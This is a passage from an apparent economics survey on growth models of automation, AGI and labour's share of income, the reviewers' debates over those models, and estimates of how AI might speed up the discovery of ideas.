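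The underlying assumption is that people do each new task first. This was reasonable while every machine had to be designed for a particular job, because someone had to invent the work and see people doing it before an engineer could mechanise it. A machine that learns new work as readily as a person does would remove the delay between inventing a task and automating it.

In the earlier example, the frontier moves from 9.4 to 9.5, and new tasks extend the line from 10.0 to 10.1. If machines can do half of the new tasks from the start, people end up with 55% of all tasks instead of 60%. To keep people's share at 60%, the economy would have to create new tasks twice as fast as it automates old ones, or ten times as fast if machines can do nine in ten of the new tasks from the start. If machines can do all of them, creating tasks faster can't maintain that share. Nordhaus objected that superintelligent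 machines would take over the work of automation itself, which would also tend to lower people's share because the frontier would move faster.

### Restrepo on work after artificial general intelligence

Seven years after the race model, Restrepo, one of its two inventors, worked out the case in which machines can do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or compute. The paper assumes that each kind of work takes a finite, though possibly enormous, amount of compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. New tasks cannot protect labour from automation in this setting, because they too would take a finite amount of compute.

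Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. His examples include producing energy, growing food and doing science. All other work is supplementary. This may include crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

He proves that the economy eventually uses compute for all bottleneck work. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which two trading partners gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best. That principle suggests that people would keep some essential jobs and machines would take the others. But the mach
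side of the economy keeps growing, while the number of people does not. If only people did some essential job, its output would stay flat as everything else grew, and eventually it would become profitable to use compute for that job too.

If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is output per unit of compute. People and machines have become perfect substitutes, and labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). When Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. When Q is a hundred times H, they receive 1%. Their pay is the same in both cases, because a worker earns exactly what the compute to replace them would cost. Supplementary work offers no escape from this ceiling. If people in hospitality earned more than the compute to replace them, firms would buy the compute.

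Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, so for eight billion people H is between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. All the world's computers together have a capacity of about 10^21, according to a 2023 estimate, so by this measure people still have at least 80,000 times as much. If compute doubled every year, it would match H in 16 to 23 years, and ten years later labour's share could not exceed 0.1%. The brain figures are a loose stand-in, though, because the model depends on how much compute it takes to do a job, which varies with the software.

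Workers as a group do not become poorer in this model. If a small group of them cut themselves off and kept producing as they did before AGI, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy puts people where they add most to output, so their pay in the wider economy must be at least as high. The argument assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, the separate group must outbid the machines' owners for it, and total wages can fall, as in Hanson's model. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to make land and energy more plentiful too.

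The guarantee covers total wages, not each person's. If compute is scarce, automation is gradual and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and software holds automation back, each software advance takes effect at once, and pay can jump up or down. People whose skill is the last one on a production line to be automated earn a large premium until the software arrives, then lose it immediately because their skill is no longer scarce in any other task.

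In the model, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AGI also does scientific research, output grows faster, at a rate of g_Q·(1 + 1/(1 − φ)), where g_Q is the growth rate of compute and φ has the same meaning as in the earlier discussion of finding ideas. If compute grows by 10% a year and φ is −2, output grows by 13.3% a year. Growth does not explode, mainly because Restrepo sets the growth of compute outside the model. An economy that spent its extra output on more computers would not be bound by that limit.

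The weakest premise is probably that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work. Restrepo defends it with the example of therapy, arguing that few patients would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless system with the skill of the world's best. The argument is persuasive where people want a result, but less so where they want a person, as an audience at a live concert may, since no amount of compute turns a machine into a person. The model's ceiling on wages would not apply to work of that kind, and the model doesn't address how much of it there would be, which depends on people's tastes. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their published comments, praise the economic definition of AGI for making a rigorous discussion possible.

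### Growth models without new tasks

Most growth models after the race model leave out new tasks. Aghion and colleagues keep the set of tasks fixed and rely on Baumol's cost disease instead. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu's 2024 model also keeps the set fixed. In it, automation raises capital's share and better machines lower it, so the share can stay constant without new work for people.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why they made this choice for their accounting of American productivity growth. Their tasks are complements (σ below 1), so adding a task can reduce output. If ten units of input are spread evenly over the tasks and σ = 0.5, output is 2.5 with two tasks but only 1.1 with three, because the same input must cover one more essential task. With σ = 2, adding the third task raises output from 20 to 30, because variety is useful in itself.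 Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by having each new task replace an old one.

Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. In the equations, a better procedure is the same as a more productive machine or worker in that task. They also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, but left it for later research because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

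Jones and Tonetti also assume that a task never goes back from machines to people. With a fixed list of tasks, the number that people do can then only shrink, and labour keeps its share of income only if the remaining tasks become more valuable.

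## How tasks that resist automation limit growth

Aghion and colleagues model tasks as complements (with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1), so the tasks that machines cannot do limit output. They use Baumol's cost disease to explain how these tasks can become valuable enough for labour to keep its share of income.

As in Zeira's model, one worker or, in an automated task, one unit of capital produces one unit of a task. With an automated share β, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β) workers, so

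Y = A·[β·(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)·(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is negative. (The printed chapter gives ρ the wrong sign. The 2017 working paper has it right.) With σ = 0.5, A = 1 and one worker, the equation becomes

1/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²

If machines do half the tasks and there are two units of capital, output is 2.67. As capital increases without limit, output approaches 4, only 50% more, because one worker still has to do the other half of the tasks. The ceiling is 1/(1 − β)², where β is the share of tasks that machines do, so it rises to 16 when machines do three quarters of the tasks and to 10,000 when they do 99%. Each time automation halves the tasks left to people, the ceiling quadruples. Growth in this economy therefore needs both more capital and continuing automation.

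### The race over capital's share

Capital's share of income depends on how many tasks machines do and how much people spend on each. At the start of the example, each automated task uses 4 units of capital and each human task uses 2 units of labour. Each automated task produces twice as much output as a human one, and with σ = 0.5 that output sells for a quarter of the price. People therefore spend half as much on each automated task as on each human one. There are equal numbers of automated and human tasks, so capital earns half as much as labour, or a third of all income.

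The same steps for any σ below 1 give

capital's share / labour's share = (β/(1 − β))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ

The first term rises as machines take over more tasks. The second falls as capital accumulates, because ρ is negative. Aghion and colleagues describe the outcome as a race between automation and Baumol's cost disease.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Capital's share | Wage |
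|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.67 | 33% | 1.78 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 3.00 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 18 | 3.79 | 5% | 3.59 |
| 3/4 | 18 | 10.67 | 33% | 7.11 |

Automation alone raises output by an eighth and cuts wages by 44%. Adding capital alone raises output by 42% and doubles wages, but capital's share of income almost disappears. With both, output and wages quadruple, and capital's share returns to exactly one third. There are then three times as many automated tasks as human ones, and people spend a sixth as much on each automated task as on each human one.

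In the second row, firms use machines for only two thirds of tasks, although they could use them for three quarters. If they automated more than two thirds, each automated task would get so little capital that a machine would cost more than a worker. Automating another task raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour.

### Why automation acts like better workers

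It would be natural to model automation as an improvement in machines. In this model it has the opposite effect. The production function can also be written as

Y = A·F(B·K, C·L)

where B = β^(−1/(1−σ)) measures the effectiveness of capital and C = (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)) that of labour. When β rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in the example, C goes from 4 to 16 and B falls from 4 to 1.78. Automation makes workers four times as effective and machines less than half as effective.

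The same workers, working no faster, have half as many tasks to cover, so each of these tasks, which had been holding output back, gets twice as much labour. The capital stock has to cover one and a half times as many tasks, which leaves less for each. If the tasks were substitutes (σ above 1), both effects would reverse, because using capital for more tasks would matter more than having less of it for each.

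The result helps with an old problem. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that steady growth with constant income shares requires technical progress to act as if it multiplied workers, yet most visible progress is in machines. Trammell (2023) discusses this problem in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, one of two reviews commissioned by The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research. Trammell calls the literal picture absurd, because workers would move ever faster beside machines that never change. The task model gives a more believable account, in which machines take over work and people concentrate on what is left. Trammell thinks it belongs in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory.

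### Automating a constant fraction of what is left

Aghion and colleagues choose paths for β and simulate the results instead of explaining what determines the pace of automation. They argue that small changes in assumptions about how firms come to automate tasks would determine which of the two opposing forces dominates, and that economists know too little to choose among those assumptions.

In one simulation, automation is the only source of technical progress, and each year machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. No tasks are automated in year 0. The effectiveness of labour then grows at a constant rate of θ/(1 − σ), set at 2% a year. With σ = 0.5, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. They would do half of all tasks after 69 years and 95% after about 300, but never quite all of them.

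Output growth settles at 2%. Capital's share of income rises from zero towards one third and levels off there, even as the fraction of tasks done by people falls almost to zero. The same split follows from the saving rate (21% of output) and depreciation rate (5% a year) used earlier. With 2% growth, these rates bring capital to three times annual output, and when σ = 0.5 and A = 1, capital's share is the inverse of that ratio.

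Industries that are already automated keep shrinking as a share of GDP. The total automated share stays constant only because newly automated work is continually added.

The same arithmetic gives the long-run effect of faster automation:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 3% | 6% | 52% |
| 6% | 12% | 81% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 100% |

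Faster automation raises growth permanently but does not make it accelerate without limit. In the first three rows, wages eventually grow as fast as output, though faster automation leaves labour with a smaller share of income. In the last row, automation outpaces saving. Capital becomes the scarce input, its share of income rises to 100%, and output is proportional to capital, as in the AK model. Pascual Restrepo pointed out this possibility to Aghion and colleagues, who had otherwise found that labour would keep about two thirds of income.

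The steady path also requires A to be constant. If A rises by 1% and the economy automates 1% of its remaining tasks each year, growth rises to 3%, but capital's share drifts towards zero because better machines make automated goods even cheaper. Machines have improved over the last two centuries, so the requirement fits history poorly, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge this as a shortcoming.

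### A constant share with accelerating growth

Another simulation lets A grow by 2% a year and adjusts automation to keep capital's share exactly constant. For that, β has to grow at the rate

(1 − β)·(1 − σ)·g_k

where g_k is the growth rate of capital per worker. If σ and β are both 0.5 and capital per worker grows by 4% a year, β has to grow by 1% of itself, from 50% to 50.5%. If automation is slower than this, capital's share falls. If it is faster, the share rises. Aghion and colleagues call the condition a knife-edge, and nothing in the model makes the economy follow it.

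Output growth on this path is

g_Y = g_A + β·g_K

If capital grew as fast as output, growth would be g_A/(1 − β), or 4% with half the tasks automated and 8% with three quarters. This is the growth formula from Zeira's model, but growth now rises without a rise in capital's share. In the simulation, growth accelerates for 150 years while the division of income stays the same. Automation then stops, and capital's share starts to fall.

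So a stable labour share is weak evidence that growth will stay stable. Anyone looking for signs of an acceleration in the income statistics could miss it if the economy were near this path. An economy is unlikely to follow the path exactly, but it could stay close for a few decades without deliberate adjustment.

### Thirty-year bursts of automation

The last simulation is meant to reproduce the recent American combination of a high capital share and slow growth. Automation switches on or off every thirty years. While it is on, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth and capital's share tend to rise. While it is off, the automated fraction of tasks, β, stays constant. Throughout, A grows by 0.4% a year, which tends to lower capital's share during the pauses. At year 100, growth is relatively low and capital's share is still relatively high.

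Aghion and colleagues themselves call the resemblance to the United States superficial and note that other values for the growth of A and β produce a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that later rises instead of falling.

Trammell objects that the exercise is ad hoc. If automation fluctuates, growth and income shares will obviously fluctuate too, and nothing in the simulation explains the thirty-year rhythm. He suspects the exercise was meant to match the Kaldor facts more closely by removing the upward trend in capital's share that the steady-automation model produces. He considers that trend a strength of the model.

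The objection seems right. The simulation shows that the model can reproduce the recent American record, but this is easy to achieve when the modeller can freely choose the path of automation.

### Whether capital's share has really risen

Trammell wants to keep the trend because he thinks capital's share has risen, both recently and over the longer run, along with the ratio of capital to output. In an ordinary production function with a constant σ, a rise in both implies that σ is above 1. The economist Thomas Piketty accepted this conclusion, although much other evidence points to a σ below 1.

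The task model removes the conflict because it allows capital's share and the ratio of capital to output to rise together even when σ is below 1. If machines in the example do 80% of tasks instead of 75%, with 18 units of capital per worker, capital's share is 47%, up from a third at the start. The ratio of capital to output is 1.36, up from 0.75, and σ is still 0.5. An economist who fitted an ordinary production function to these numbers would wrongly conclude that machines and workers were substitutes.

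The other reviewer, Benzell (2023), doubts that the owners of machines have gained a larger share of income. *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* argues that the statistics count profits as capital income. Suppose wages take $60 of every $100 of output. The remaining $40 looks like a capital share of 40%, but if $12 of it comes from firms' power to charge more than their costs, machines and buildings earn only $28. Aghion and colleagues had mentioned growing market power as one possible cause of the rise in capital's share, whereas Benzell sees it as a reason to think that economists are measuring something other than the return to capital. He thinks it more likely that σ is below 1 and that the share of physical capital has been falling.

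Benzell's own research offers an explanation for the profits. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Saint-Jacques, 2022) adds a third input to ordinary capital and labour, one that digital technology cannot copy. As capital and labour become more abundant, this scarce input limits growth. Benzell suggests that its earnings appear in the statistics as profits. An earlier version, *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* (Benzell and Brynjolfsson, 2019), called the input "genius" and emphasised superstar workers. In both papers the bottleneck is much rarer than ordinary human tasks, so most workers would gain little from it.

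The industry data collected by Aghion and colleagues don't settle the disagreement. Capital's measured share has increased in many American industries, including farming, construction, car making and retail. In education, health and government, it fell sharply between 1950 and 1980 and has been roughly flat or slightly up since 1990. In transport equipment, it has risen in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but fallen in Italy and the United Kingdom since 1995. By 2014, capital's share in that industry was above 50% in the United States and about 20% in the United Kingdom, a gap far too wide to be explained by automation alone.

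Robots should give a cleaner test of whether automation raises capital's share, because some industries buy far more of them than others. Car makers bought more than 56% of the new industrial robots installed in 2014, and no other industry bought as many as 12%. American industries that added more robots between 2004 and 2014 did not see noticeably larger increases in capital's share. In a more formal study covering 1993 to 2007, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels also found no systematic link between robots and income shares, though robots did appear to raise labour productivity.

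Trammell reads this as support for the model, since productivity rises and capital's share does not. That is only partly convincing, because the model predicts a stable share for the whole economy and allows capital's share to rise inside an automating industry while that industry shrinks. The finding fits better if each industry is a bundle of complementary tasks, so that the same offsetting effects occur within it. Robots were also still a small part of the capital stock, and changes in unions and market power could easily have hidden their effect.

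### What happens if automation reduces saving

In all these simulations, people save a constant fraction of output, whoever receives the income. Benzell considers this the main weakness of the analysis. In a standard model of a single family that lives forever, saving adjusts until the interest rate is constant in the long run. In an overlapping-generations model, where young workers save for retirement and old people spend their savings, saving depends on who receives the income.

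Automation can then reduce the saving that funds it, because it moves income from young workers, who save, to retired owners of capital, who spend. Suppose workers save 31.5% of their wages and nobody else saves. With labour's share at two thirds, the economy saves 21% of output, as before. If labour's share falls to one half, saving falls to under 16%. With 2% annual growth and 5% annual depreciation, the capital stock eventually falls from 3 years' output to 2.25. With σ below 1, scarcer capital also takes a larger share of income, which reduces saving further.

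*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) shows that lower saving can outweigh higher productivity and leave everyone worse off in the long run. Kotlikoff describes the sequence in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* A breakthrough makes software more durable or more capable, so demand for programmers rises. Young people earn more and save more, and the economy booms. But the old software remains in use, and new programmers must compete with code written by people who have since retired or died. Wages fall, the young save less, and the capital stock shrinks, possibly until output is lower than it would have been without the breakthrough.

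In *Robots*, Sachs and colleagues (2015) find that robots are most likely to make later generations poorer when saving is already low and when people readily swap automatable goods for others. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots cause these losses, while large ones make later generations richer. Governments can prevent the losses by redistributing income between generations.

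These models depend on strong assumptions. *Robots Are Us* assumes that people leave nothing to their children, and Kotlikoff reports that journals repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural. The result also depends on owners of capital saving less than workers. If owners save more, as rich households tend to, a shift of income towards capital raises investment.

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a lower saving rate affects the level of output more than its long-run growth. In the simulation that automates 1% of remaining tasks a year, growth still settles at 2% as long as the economy saves more than 7% of output, but output along the way and labour's share are both lower. Benzell is right that assuming a fixed saving rate rules out the possibility that automation makes later generations poorer. The assumption also makes interest rates harder to interpret. He and his co-authors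 found that even automation at five times its historical pace would not have raised rates, because ageing populations and other forces were pushing saving up.

Aghion and colleagues replied in February 2023 that the two reviewers had made many excellent points, and wrote "we agree with them all". It is hard to agree with both on capital's share, though, because Trammell thinks it has risen and Benzell thinks it has probably fallen once profits are taken out.

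### Machines that also improve

The steady-automation simulation left no room for better machines. Aghion and colleagues suggested that the model could include them if technical progress improved only capital, at exactly the rate at which automation dilutes it. The two effects on capital would then cancel, and the remaining effect would be the same as making workers more productive. They thought such an exact match looked like a coincidence, though they cited work by Gene Grossman and colleagues in which something similar is the best choice for an economy.

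The cancellation cannot last if machines are equally good at every automated task. When σ is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks, machines can become only four times as good before every task is automated. That takes 70 years if they improve by 2% a year.

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) developed the idea in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*. In their model, progress comes only from automation and better machines. The balance between the two can keep both the growth rate and capital's share of income constant, even though nothing makes workers themselves more effective.

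An example with σ = 0.5 shows how the balance can last. Each year firms automate 1% of the tasks people still do. Each new machine initially costs as much as the workers it replaces, then improves by 4% a year. Automation moves 1% of labour's income to capital each year. Improvement makes the output of existing machines cheaper, which reduces capital's share of income by 2% of its current level each year. These two effects cancel out when labour has two thirds of income and capital one third, and output per worker then grows by 2% a year.

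This balance holds without fine tuning. When capital's share is above one third, improvements in machines lower it by more than automation raises it, so it falls back toward one third, and the reverse happens when it is below. Machines can keep improving indefinitely because the newest ones always start out inefficient. As wages rise, it becomes profitable to automate tasks at which machines are less and less efficient. The example still assumes that automation continues at a constant pace, and the model would need a theory of invention to explain why.

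Jones and Liu also use their framework to explain why computers have had so little effect on total growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a later essay by Charles Jones, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, without making its user 100 million times as productive. If σ = 0.5 and machines become 100 million times better at tasks that account for 1% of spending, total output rises by only about 2%, even after firms move the freed resources to other tasks.

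In the example, if machines improve by 8% a year instead of 4%, capital's share eventually falls to 20% and long-run growth stays at 2%. But if firms automate 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, capital's share rises to one half and growth doubles to 4%.

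## Automating the production of ideas

Machines have long been taking over research tasks. Aghion and colleagues cite typing papers, fetching library material and analysing data in economics, and sequencing genomes and exploring chemical reactions in the natural sciences. Automating research could matter more than automating a factory, because the ideas it helps to find can raise the productivity of everyone who uses them.

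To isolate this effect, they let people make goods with ideas alone, so that Y = A·L, and use machines only in research:

new ideas per year = A^φ·F(B·K, C·S)

S is the number of researchers, K is the stock of research machines, and φ again describes how existing knowledge affects the discovery of new ideas. B and C have the same formulas as in the production of goods, except that β is now the share of research tasks that machines do. C = (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)) is therefore how effective automation makes each researcher.

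The elasticity of substitution (σ) is now between research tasks, and it is below 1. Brilliant chemistry does not produce a drug if nobody runs the clinical trials. The scarcest input therefore limits research. In a growing economy machines become plentiful while researchers do not, so the equation approaches

new ideas per year = A^φ·C·S

apart from a constant. This is Jones's idea production function with "effective researchers", C·S, in place of researchers.

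### A single burst of automation

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the share of research tasks done by machines rises from half to three quarters and then stays there. C rises from 4 to 16, so the same researchers find ideas four times as fast. With φ at −2 and the number of researchers growing by 1% a year, the growth rate of ideas jumps from 0.33% to 1.33%. But ideas then accumulate faster, and each one makes the next harder to find. Growth falls to 0.75% after 30 years and eventually returns to 0.33%.

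The burst permanently raises the level of knowledge, leaving it 59% higher than it would have been. With φ = 0, it is four times as high. Economists call this a level effect rather than a growth effect, but the extra growth still lasts for decades.

The result depends on both φ and σ. If φ were 1, as in Romer's model, growth would quadruple permanently. If σ were 1, even a single burst would raise long-run growth (from 0.40% to 0.44% at φ = −2, for example), because extra output pays for more research machines, which produce more ideas. If σ were above 1, research would not need people, and accumulating machines would make growth explode even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to regard a σ below 1 as the natural case.

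### Automation that continues

Now suppose that each year machines take over a constant fraction θ of the research tasks that people still do. C then grows at a constant rate, and ideas grow in the long run at

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_C = θ/(1 − σ) is the growth rate of their effectiveness. Jones's original formula has only g_S, so growth stops when the number of researchers stops growing. With continuous automation, a constant number of researchers can sustain growth, because they concentrate on an ever shorter list of tasks.

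If σ is 0.5 and 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, g_C is 2%, as in the production of goods. If the number of researchers is constant, the stock of ideas then grows by 2% a year when φ = 0 and by about 0.67% a year when φ = −2.

| Remaining research tasks automated each year | Growth in number of researchers | Growth of ideas, φ = 0.8 | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.33% |
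| 1% | None | 10% | 2% | 0.67% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| 3% | None | 30% | 6% | 2% |

The formula holds only while research machines stay plentiful, which requires their number to grow faster than C·S. Aghion and colleagues note that this happens, for example, if φ is above 0. At φ = −2 with a constant population, output and the stock of machines would grow by only 0.67% a year while C grew by 2%, so machines would become the scarce input and growth would fade. To sustain 0.67% growth, the machines must also improve by more than 1.33% a year, and computers have improved far faster than that.

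The model again takes the pace of automation as given, which is a harder problem. In slides on the chapter, Aghion and colleagues point out that automation arrives at "just the right rate" and ask whether population growth might be needed to drive it. Somebody has to discover how to automate each research task, and those discoveries may become harder to make as well. If so, a constant number of researchers would automate a smaller fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth would slow again.

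Past automation also complicates forecasts. In an October 2025 talk on the model of Aghion and colleagues, Charles Jones noted that automation had gone on for decades, so past growth already includes some of its effect. If AI merely continues the trend, growth may not rise. It rises only if AI increases θ, which Jones thought possible given the rapid progress of reasoning models. He also considered a more pessimistic reading, in which electricity, semiconductors and the internet kept growth from slowing. AI might then be the latest such invention and keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

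### Measuring how hard ideas are to find

In the table, the same pace of automation produces growth of 0.67% or 10%, depending on φ. The best-known estimates of φ come from the project that produced the earlier figures on computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate produced by research divided by the number of researchers. If φ were 1, this ratio would stay constant.

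"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth across the whole American economy in each decade with spending on research and other intellectual property. It divides that spending by the earnings of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could pay for. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

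Economy-wide figures could be misleading if the extra researchers were spread over more and more products and those working on each product achieved as much as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise for chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth that research produced, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the implied φ. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor density grew by 35%, so φ is 1 − 7/35 = 0.8.

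| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Publicly traded firms, over three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.1 to −0.8 |
| American economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | −2.8 to −5.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | −3.5 to −6.2 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have the highest φ in the table. Strong demand for better chips led companies to keep adding researchers, and fast progress soon made further improvements harder. On one measure, though, research on cotton became slightly more productive. In two areas of cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling, so ideas in a young field may get easier to find at first. But fewer than 5% of the firms had close to constant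 research productivity. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the firm-level analysis with three decades of data from China and Germany and also found a decline.

These estimates do not separate out the effect of past automation. If automation made researchers 2% more effective each year in ways the spending figures don't capture, ideas would have become harder to find even faster than the table implies, and φ for the American economy would be about −3.7 instead of −2.4.

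### Fewer ideas or less growth from each idea?

Measuring ideas by growth assumes that a given number of ideas always produces the same growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, avoid that assumption by counting patents. They linked patents to census records for all American companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the familiar pattern of flat growth in sales per worker while research spending tripled, but patents per research dollar rose. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% later got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more.

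The increase also appears when Fort and colleagues count only breakthrough patents or weight patents by citations from others, which suggests that low-quality patents don't explain it. The link between a company's patents and its productivity growth hasn't weakened either, but the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now gain less from one another's ideas, and they mention other influences on growth, including regulation and market structure.

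The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they say their title would be more accurate if it were about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Patents also miss many ideas. The newer findings still matter for automated research, because if growth has slowed for reasons outside the laboratory, the true φ for finding ideas is higher than −2. Automation would then produce more ideas than the estimates imply, but the same obstacles could keep those ideas from raising growth.

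### The burden of knowledge and the supply of ideas

Even if ideas are getting harder to find, AI might remove part of the cause. Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009 that researchers face a growing burden of knowledge, because they have to learn more before they can add anything new. Inventors now get their first patents later in life and work in larger teams. The burden comes from the limits of human minds, so a machine that can take in far more of the literature would not need a decade of training or a team of narrow specialists.

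Another explanation is "fishing out", in which people find the easy ideas first and leave the harder ones. An AI system would face the same shortage of easy ideas. Aghion and colleagues compare the burden of knowledge to a problem with the fishermen, which AI may solve without changing "what is in the pond".

The estimates of φ cannot separate the burden of knowledge from fishing out, since both mean that more researchers are needed for the same growth. Suppose φ is −2 and effective research grows by 2% a year, so that ideas grow by 0.67% a year. If the burden of knowledge accounts for the whole gap between −2 and 0, removing it would raise φ to 0 and triple the growth of ideas to 2%. If fishing out accounts for the whole gap, AI's ability to read everything would leave φ unchanged.

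### AI as a search through combinations

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) include both problems in a model where new ideas are combinations of old ones. Ten ideas can form 1,024 combinations, counting single ideas and the empty set, and twenty can form more than a million. Nearly all are worthless, so the difficulty is finding the valuable ones. Their examples include Atomwise, a company that uses neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs.

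Each researcher has access to A^φ ideas out of a total stock of A. With φ at 0.5, a researcher can use 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%. When the stock reaches a million, the researcher can use 1,000, or 0.1%, a decline known as the burden of knowledge. AI tools that find relevant papers raise φ, and with it long-run growth. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and they do not duplicate each other's work, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises growth from 2% to 2.5%.

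A researcher who can use twice as many ideas makes twice as many discoveries, or more than twice as many if AI predicts which combinations of ideas will work, because the number of combinations grows so fast. In one illustrative case with such AI, going from ten accessible ideas to twenty triples discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues find that this advantage speeds up research for a time but leaves long-run growth unchanged.

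That conclusion follows from their assumption that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search technology, so that its advantage fades to zero. If even a small advantage remained, growth would eventually rise without limit. They chose a version that avoids this partly because unlimited growth would break any reasonable growth model. That choice was one of convenience, and it is little evidence of how well AI will search in fifty years. The model also requires φ to lie between 0 and 1, so in the long run it cannot reproduce the estimate of about −2 for the American economy.

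### AI as a new method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, expect AI to change which problems researchers can tackle. They borrow an idea from the economist Zvi Griliches, who called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing, because breeders could use the technique to create many new varieties. They also cite optical lenses, which were useful in spectacles but opened up whole fields of science when used in microscopes and telescopes.

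Most methods of invention serve a single field, as brain scanning transformed neuroscience but did nothing for aerospace. In "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation", Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argue that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, could be a method of invention for almost any field. They expect less of industrial robots, which do specialised work, and of symbolic AI, which reasons with logical rules and where progress seemed to have stalled.

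To test whether deep learning was spreading in this way, they used keywords to sort 95,840 scientific publications from 1990 to 2015 into branches of AI. They did the same for 13,615 American patents. The number of publications on learning systems grew as follows:

| Field | 2004–2006 | 2013–2015 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 258% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% |
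| Economics | 292 | 423 | 45% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% |

By the end of 2015, nearly two thirds of AI publications were in fields outside computer science, which is good evidence that scientists in many fields were adopting the method. Patents were weaker evidence, since robotics still had more of them than learning systems. Publication counts do not measure whether the method made research more productive, since a biologist who publishes a paper using a neural network may have found nothing that older methods would have missed.

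Cockburn and colleagues also expected laboratories to replace skilled labour with capital, the same shift as a rise in β, because deep learning makes each additional search cheap. They warned that companies might hoard data and that replacing junior researchers could disrupt the careers through which people become experts. They imagined a system that quickly discovers the double helix in X-ray images of DNA, but it would probably still take a person with broad knowledge of biology to notice that the structure suggests how heredity works.

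Faster invention can also weaken the incentive to invent. Suppose a new drug earns $100 million a year until a better one replaces it. The inventor earns $1 billion if that takes ten years, but only $400 million if AI helps a rival replace the drug in four. In the model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which favours radical inventions, but it also shortens how long those inventions earn a profit. On balance, AI can therefore either increase or reduce radical research.

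Economists still disagree about the size of AI's effect on science. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a talk on joint work with Agrawal and McHale, Oettl (2026) said it depends on "where AI enters the production function".

### How quickly machines are taking over research

If machines take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, people still do about 90% of today's tasks after a decade. Recent progress looks much faster, at least in software. In his October 2025 talk, Jones estimated the productivity gain from AI in software at 25% and asked whether AI agents might automate most coding within ten years. A year later, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

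θ measures how quickly machines take over whole tasks, so the 25% gain in people's productivity at a task is not an estimate of it. The spread of AI-written code is a closer measure, but coding is only one part of research.

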